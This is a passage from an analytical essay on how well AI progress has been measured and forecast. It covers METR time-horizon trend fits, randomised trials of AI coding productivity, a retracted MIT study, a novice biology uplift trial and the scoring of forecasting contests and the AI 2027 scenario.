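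Cotra guesses that by the end of 2026, AI agents will have a horizon of over 100 hours on the sort of software tasks in METR's suite. She adds that her colleagues at METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure a horizon that long.

### Four curves through the same data

A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compares growth curves more carefully. It fits a statistical model to METR's results on individual tasks, allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and tries four curves for how the AI models' ability grows over time. These are a straight line (which means exponential growth in horizons), a quadratic curve, a power law, and a curve that levels off towards a ceiling.

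All four fitted about equally well. Their forecasts for when AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% success differed much more:

| Growth in ability | Average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Towards a ceiling | almost never | – |

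The author judged the fit by how well each version predicted a result left out of the data. That is better than scoring a curve on the points used to fit it, but it mostly tests whether the curve can fill gaps between known results. The remaining data include results from models of about the same date, so even a curve with a badly placed ceiling can predict the missing result well. The intervals in the table are also too narrow, as the author notes, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

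The power law allowed for growth slower or faster than exponential, and the data favoured faster. This is some evidence against a slowdown that had already begun, but it depends on the kind of curve, because a power law can't describe growth that accelerates before it levels off.

In one reply, a researcher on METR's side pointed out that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author added the older models, and the four versions still fitted about equally well, but the data now showed a bend that no single smooth curve fitted easily. In a follow-up comment, Korenblit fitted two straight lines, which met in early 2024. The method gave this version 64% of the weight against a single line, which Korenblit called a lean and not a clear win. The older data therefore didn't settle the shape of the trend,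 and they raised the question of whether to fit one trend or two.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a more demanding out-of-sample test. The researchers fitted eight curves to data up to a past date, used them to predict the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. They did this for Epoch's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

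On all of these except WeirdML, a constant rate of growth since 2023 gave worse predictions than curves that speed up. The best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, where models get five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. That series contains only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the growth rate would be hard to detect.

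These results make it unlikely that growth on the other three measures had already slowed by early 2026. They provide little evidence about a later slowdown, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling, and a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would have made nearly the same six-month predictions as a straight line. Epoch's researchers and Ge and colleagues both trace the recent growth to reasoning models. They differ mainly in the curve they draw for those models, and the past data fit both kinds of curve.

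### Guessing when a trend will end

Forecasters have often predicted a ceiling too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two examples besides Ge and colleagues' paper. Official forecasters predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, while installations kept growing, and the United Nations projected that falling birth rates would soon steady. The essay includes these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts are wrong. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast is an example in the other direction. They calculated that solar power could supply a fifth of the world's energy by 2027.

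For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version the essay uses, the chance that a trend of age T survives another s years is:

T / (T + s)

If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend is seven years old, which gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two. If the relevant trend instead began with reasoning models in 2024, it is only two years old, and its chance of ending within two more years is 50%. Using two trend lines instead of one, a choice METR's data left open, therefore more than doubles the estimated chance that the trend will end within two years.

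According to the essay, it is better to rely on an understanding of the process wherever there is one. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict the end of an epidemic while cases are still rising exponentially. Money set a limit of this kind on the best-known exponential trend in AI that failed to continue.

### "AI and Compute"

In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, a short analysis of the computing power used in the largest AI training runs. That computing power had grown about 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI didn't say how long this would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

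Six years of growth at the 2018 trend's rate would be 21 doublings, or an increase of about 2.4 million times. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing roughly fivefold a year, or about 16,000 times over six years. Extrapolating the 2018 trend therefore overestimates the growth by a factor of about 150.

Much of the early growth came from a one-time jump in the number of chips used. AlexNet, the image-recognition system at the start of the series, ran on two graphics chips in 2012. Researchers could move to hundreds or thousands within a few years because the total bill was still small. After that, computing power could grow only as fast as budgets and chips allowed. Suppose a leading run cost $1 million in 2018 and a dollar bought 40% more computing each year. A 2.4-million-fold increase by 2024 would then have required a single run costing over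 $300 billion, while fivefold yearly growth would have required one costing about $2 billion. Anyone could have done this calculation in 2018. *METR Time Horizons* applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning.

Growth had already slowed by 2020. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in the 2018 analysis, took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations in 2017. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 in 2020, only about twice as many, when the trend implied more than 500 times as many. But a logistic curve fitted in 2020, on the assumption that computing power was levelling off, would also have been badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, less than three years later, took over 60 times as much computing as GPT-3.

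## How much can be inferred from a single study?

METR's and Epoch AI's data show how AI systems have changed. They can't show how much difference those systems make to the people who use them, because that depends on how the same work would have gone without AI. An experiment can supply that comparison. If researchers randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, the two groups of tasks will be alike on average in every other way, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the AI. Even forecasters who use AI every day can only guess at that difference.

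### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 software developers between February and June 2025. Each worked on a large open-source project, meaning one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

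The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

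Setting the list of tasks before the coin toss avoided a weakness in some earlier studies, which counted lines of code or proposed changes. AI can raise both counts even if no more work gets done, for instance by writing longer code for the same purpose.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this formula:

log(time taken) = constant + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(predicted time without AI) + noise

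The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. The predicted time adjusts for how hard each task was. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, and they took 34% longer on average before the adjustment. After it, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Hardly anyone had expected this slowdown. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. The economists predicted a cut of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. A survey of any of these groups would have wrongly suggested that AI saved the developers time.

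The result held up under several checks. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the times developers reported. Excluding every developer who had failed to finish an assigned task gave a slowdown of 21%.

Becker and colleagues also considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and may have overused it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and spent time checking and cleaning up even those. The other three causes were that the projects were large and old, the developers knew them very well, and much of what they knew was not written anywhere an AI could read it. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task a developer had done often.

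### From one trial to a verdict on AI coding

A table in the paper lists conclusions that the trial does not support, including that AI doesn't speed up most developers, that it doesn't speed up other kinds of work, and that future systems won't speed up these same developers.

Many people drew the first of those conclusions anyway. The Birchtree blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls that the result was everywhere. In July 2026, more than a year after the trial ended, the Chinese news portal Sina was still presenting the result as a general fact under the title *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%"). The title omits the developers' experience, their projects and the date of the tools. It also gets the arithmetic wrong, since someone who needs 19% more time for each task does about 16% less per hour.

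An earlier randomised trial gave the opposite result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do a complex programming task in the summer of 2024, and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster. They described their confidence interval as large and warned that the effect might not carry over to other tools or later dates. The two trials could both be right, because Google's engineers used the company's own AI features on a task the researchers had set, while METR's developers were working on code they had known for years.

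### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on it the following February. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

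However, METR (2026) considers these data unreliable because of selection effects, meaning that the developers and tasks in the trial differed systematically from those outside it. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI.

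A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers keep tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer keeps three of the five tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 14%.

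Even the tasks that developers submitted had problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps on their own) and did unrelated work while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

METR thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that the true gain is larger than its figures, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data less cautiously, as suggesting a "material acceleration". Posts on the internet went further, claiming that the follow-up had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to these claims, which leave out that the figure for new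 recruits, who were most of the sample, was 4%, and that the intervals for both figures include zero.

The evidence for a change between the two trials is stronger than the evidence for either of the new figures. The result went from 19% more time to 18% less, a difference of 37 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15 points if the trials are treated as independent. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the difference combines the effect of better tools with the effects of everything else that changed, including which developers came back.

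*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outsider's reanalysis of data METR published, finds a time saving of 6% over the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted AI would save at least an hour, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the highest gains, which gave a saving of 20%. This is only a rough idea of how much selection could have lowered the measured saving, because TFD chose values that favour a large effect and nobody has data on the missing tasks.

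METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, about how much AI helped them. At the median, they said they worked three times as fast and produced between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, at about the time METR was measuring a slowdown in its first trial. The people and the questions differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But the developers in that trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew this, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

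Two much larger studies used records of work instead of people's impressions. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both simpler assistants and newer agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, this was because reviewing the code took longer. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports similar results from researchers at MIT and the Wharton School, who studied over 100,000 developers. Agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of proposed changes by 65% but software releases by only 20%.

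Together, these studies make it likely that AI now speeds up code writing in many settings. None of them updates METR's 19% figure, because they measure value, code or finished software, while METR's trial measured how long a given task takes.

### Why the interval is too narrow for a new setting

METR's confidence interval, from 2% to 39% longer, allows for the somewhat different average that another 246 tasks of the same kind would have given. Becker and colleagues also tried a method that allows for chance in which developers took part, and the interval became somewhat wider. Both intervals apply to experienced developers working on mature open-source projects with the tools of early 2025.

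A manager at another company has a different question, which concerns the trial's external validity, or how far its result holds for other people, tasks, tools or dates. The manager needs a prediction interval, which includes the variation from one setting to another:

standard error for a new setting = √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the trial's standard error. The between-setting spread, τ, is how far the true effect in another setting typically lies from the true effect in METR's.

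The trial's 95% confidence interval is 37 points wide and extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error is 37/3.92, or 9.4 points. Suppose that τ, the standard deviation of the true effect across settings, is 15 points. This figure is only illustrative, because τ can't be measured from a trial in one setting. The combined standard error is then √(9.4² + 15²), or 17.7 points, and 1.96 times that is about 35. The 95% range for a new setting therefore runs from 16% less time to 54% more. The trial showed fairly clearly that AI slowed down the developers who took part, but under this assumption it leaves open whether AI would slow down developers in a new setting.

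Making the trial bigger would not help much:

| Assumed between-setting spread | 95% range with METR's sample | 95% range with an unlimited sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1% to +37% | +19% exactly |
| 15 points | −16% to +54% | −10% to +48% |
| 30 points | −43% to +81% | −40% to +78% |

The range in the top row differs slightly from METR's interval because METR worked in logarithms. With a spread of 15 points, testing an unlimited number of similar tasks would narrow the range from 70 points to 58. Testing AI in several companies would help more.

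Other studies give some idea of the true spread. Becker and colleagues list six earlier ones, including the Google trial, and all six found gains, from 21% to 65%. Some of those figures refer to time and others to output, so they aren't directly comparable. But Google's engineers took about 21% less time, which is 40 points from METR's result and outside the range of −16% to +54%, so a spread of 15 points may be too small. The ranges in the table are also centred on METR's 19% slowdown, which leaves out the other six studies. Someone who included them would have expected AI to do better than that in a new company.

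The confidence intervals around METR's time horizons have the same problem. They account for how the results might vary with a different sample of similar tasks, but not for how they might differ on other kinds of work.

### Unsound data

A study's confidence intervals don't allow for the possibility that its data are worthless. In late 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024). The paper claimed that a large, unnamed American firm had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists, in three waves and in random order. Scientists with the tool had supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product prototypes using the new materials had supposedly risen by 17%.

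MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Student privacy rules kept MIT from explaining what it had found. The paper's figures are not reliable enough to use.

By then, Futurism reports, the Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic had covered the paper. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* says that MIT had promoted the work and that a Nobel laureate in economics had been impressed by it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists, among documents on the case, a March 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. That report presumably discussed the paper. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote, said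 they went public because the paper was influencing projections of AI's effect on science, even though no journal had published it.

The paper reported a large sample and random assignment, which careful readers look for. Readers had to trust the author about both, because they could hardly check without the firm's name.

Even a small risk of unsound data limits how much one study should change anyone's mind. Suppose a striking result has a 50% chance of appearing if a claim is true and a 0.5% chance if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 100. Now suppose one study in 20 has worthless data, and such a study produces the striking result half the time whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is false, the chance of seeing the result is now 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3%. If the claim is true, the chance is still 50%, so the ratio falls from 100 to about 17. In general,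 the stronger a result looks, the more of the remaining doubt comes from the chance that something is wrong with the study.

### Results that newer models overtake

A sound study can also go out of date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. AI systems do well on written biology tests, and some experts fear that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

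The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and practised forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit, so this result doesn't prove that AI doesn't help. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

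Hong and colleagues used several tasks, so they could estimate the variation between tasks, which METR could not. They calculated that on a new task of the same type, AI would multiply a beginner's chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is a prediction interval, but it covers only new tasks and new people, with the AI models of mid-2025.

Newer models soon surpassed the ones used in the trial. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived two weeks before the end. By February 2026, when Hong and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about four times as long as GPT-5's on METR's software tasks. Software tasks are not laboratory work, so this doesn't prove that the newer models would have helped beginners more, but a trial of older models can't rule it out. Hong and colleagues warn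 against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Some of these studies' findings may outlast their headline figures. In the laboratory study, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. A better text model would not necessarily change that. METR's 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, but its finding that developers misjudge their own speed is about people, and it remains a good reason to distrust surveys.

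### When one study deserves more weight

Preregistration, recording the main measure and the analysis before seeing the results, makes a study more credible. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. Otherwise, they could have built the paper around one task, growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. With so many tasks and subgroups, one such result could easily be luck. The estimate of 1.4 also deserves some caution, because the researchers designed that analysis after the trial.

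Open data let other people look for mistakes. TFD could recalculate METR's results and test how much the missing tasks might matter, but outsiders could not do this for the materials paper.

Replication is even more valuable when a different team does it. METR's follow-up used the same method as the first trial, so any fault in the method could affect both. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained their own models, which allowed them to correct the advice in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling table. Replications in different settings also let researchers measure how much results vary between settings, which they can't do with a single trial.

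Finally, the effect should be large compared with that spread. With METR's standard error and a spread of 15 points, an effect has to exceed 35 points before the 95% range for a new setting excludes zero, and the 19% slowdown is well below that. If the trial had found that AI cut the time in half, the range would have been 15% to 85% less time, and a manager at another company could have expected at least some benefit.

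## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The specialists whom METR asked to predict the result of its first coding trial got even the direction wrong. One case isn't enough to judge forecasters' accuracy, but since 2021 forecasters have answered a few dozen questions about AI that now have known outcomes, and the organisers have published the numbers.

A forecaster does well on a yes-or-no question by giving a high probability to what later happens. For a quantity, one can check how close the median forecast was to the outcome and how often the forecasters' ranges contained it.

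### Two early contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had forecasters on the platform Hypermind predict the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks. For June 2022 they expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and about 57% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The best scores by then were about 50% on MATH and 68% on MMLU.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt, who knew the field, and from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. The Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

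The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields. They could revise their answers until October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved. For four of the AI questions, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

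| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the outcomes as independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four, so the true ratio is much lower. Few AI experts took part in the tournament, and only nine of them gave a date for advanced AI.

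The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate.

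Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula. This agrees with what Tetlock found for political experts. However, the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the olympiad gold.

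### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

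In five questions, respondents predicted the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which changed two of the starting scores substantially.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | What the tasks involve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Research problems in machine learning with no single right answer |
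| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | Real software problems in Python |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | Professional cybersecurity contests |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Simple computer use |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | Extremely hard mathematics |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code a model starts with and 1 is that of human experts.

These forecasts were better than those in the earlier contests, though they look a little less accurate when judged by how much they expected scores to change. On Cybench, forecasters expected the score to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a rise of about 16 points from o3's score, and the actual rise was 9.

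The FrontierMath median was also accurate partly by luck. According to Epoch AI, the median of forecasts made before o3 was around 30% below the outcome, and the median of those made after it was around 10% too high. These errors offset each other, so the combined median was almost exactly right. Epoch AI's writer also guessed too high, expecting in May 2025 that the score would be clearly above 50% by the end of the year.

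Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters had written to find out why their Cybench forecasts were wrong. Some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and had just said that the benchmark looked hard. Many also thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because evidence of skill at cyberattacks would bring scrutiny. Epoch AI presents this explanation as a guess, since most forecasters gave no reasons.

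The forecasters who overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified had plausible reasons. Its coding tasks suit reasoning models, companies work hard to raise their scores on it, and scores on many benchmarks climb quickly towards saturation once they start to rise. Epoch AI was puzzled that the best score hadn't come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems explained the gap, because other analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty.

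Later evidence makes faulty problems a more likely cause. In February 2026, as The Decoder reported, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59% of them reject correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others, and had not seen the expected answers in training, would score about 84%. The forecasters may therefore have predicted the models' abilities more accurately than their benchmark scores.

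### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. AI Digest asked them to forecast the combined annualised revenue (a full year's revenue at the current rate) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, so even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

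Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Less than 0.5% did in 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the outcome was about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a small round number.

Four questions concerned the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise the level for cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would do so for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised both. It also raised the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though the median forecaster had given this only a 30% chance. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give beginners meaningful help with such weapons. The question was settled by OpenAI's judgement of its own models, which is weaker evidence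 than a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran. The fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

The forecasters' ranges were also more reliable for benchmarks than for revenue. About a third of the forecasters gave usable 80% ranges. On the four benchmarks whose outcomes Epoch AI has not since revised, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, so the forecasters judged their uncertainty fairly well. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the outcome.

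### What the newer panels expected for 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Some of its questions about 2026 already have partial answers. Todd (2026) collected several of these in October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He is on the panel and included his own mistakes.

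| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | below 32% for most panelists | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | at least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 h 6 min by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
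| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% for most panelists | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecast is the most striking of these because the panelists were predicting only about eight months ahead. While the survey was still open, METR published a result for the Mythos preview that was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours and not far below the superforecasters' 3.5.

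The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that the median expert seems to be "substantially underestimating" progress. Its main example is LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In the institute's survey, held in November and December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

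A reader's comment on that article makes the jump look smaller. The benchmark had only 15 problems at that point, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by any AI from three to five. With only 15 problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, but he may be using a different set of problems, since the benchmark's problems change. Both figures are well above the median expert's forecast for 2026.

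Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters even more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd gave a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and Todd thinks that could take several years, so it is too early to score these forecasts.

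People have also forecast how good AI would become at forecasting. Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity on the institute's own benchmark, a result that favours Cowen's forecast. Parity here means that AI and the best human forecasters are statistically indistinguishable (De Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). That September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

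Forecasters have not underestimated everything. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### A scenario that ran too fast

By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of progress. It described in detail how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027 and included many numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared those predictions with what had happened and concluded that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

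OpenAI's valuation shows roughly what such a figure means. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out and reached $500 billion by October. The increase took about six months instead of two, a third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was also predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it was only 74.5% at that point. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion.

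The overall percentage depends on how one combines these results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors consider computing power less informative about the pace of AI progress, so they averaged by category instead and got between 58% and 66%.

In August 2026 they graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, and one author uses about 75%. Comparing this figure with the first grading doesn't reliably show how much AI has caught up with the scenario, because the authors had removed old predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025 that had been far too high, and changed how they graded AI's contribution to research. Their largest error was about how much attention the public would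 pay to AI, the same kind of question on which AI Digest's forecasters had predicted too high.

These authors graded their own work, but they published the predictions and resolutions so that others can check them. Todd describes the *AI 2027* scenario as the path its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were later than the scenario's. Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for AI that outperforms human programmers, while the group's model gave December 2028. He now thinks his 2030 date looks better.

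Even so, *AI 2027* came closer to the actual pace than many forecasts by people who expected slower progress. Its revenue forecast eventually proved too low as well. Todd compares its forecast of $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026 with about $65 billion for Anthropic.

### Dates for human-level AI

The best-known AI forecasts are dates for machines that match people at most work. They vary widely:

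| Who forecast | When | What they forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | October 2022 | "Advanced AI", with four tests | 2060 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | October 2022 | The same | 2046 |
| Metaculus users | October 2022 | A general AI system, with stricter tests | 2040 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | The same | 2032 |
| AI Digest's forecasters | around the end of 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2030 |
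| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

Nobody can score these forecasts yet. Even in 2042, the outcome will reveal little about the accuracy of a forecast that gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by then, because both outcomes were equally likely under that forecast. Scoring it properly would require many similar forecasts or a full set of probabilities for earlier and later years.

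The two rows for December 2024 come from a survey of researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, summarises them. The researchers' median forecast was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for when every occupation could be automated.

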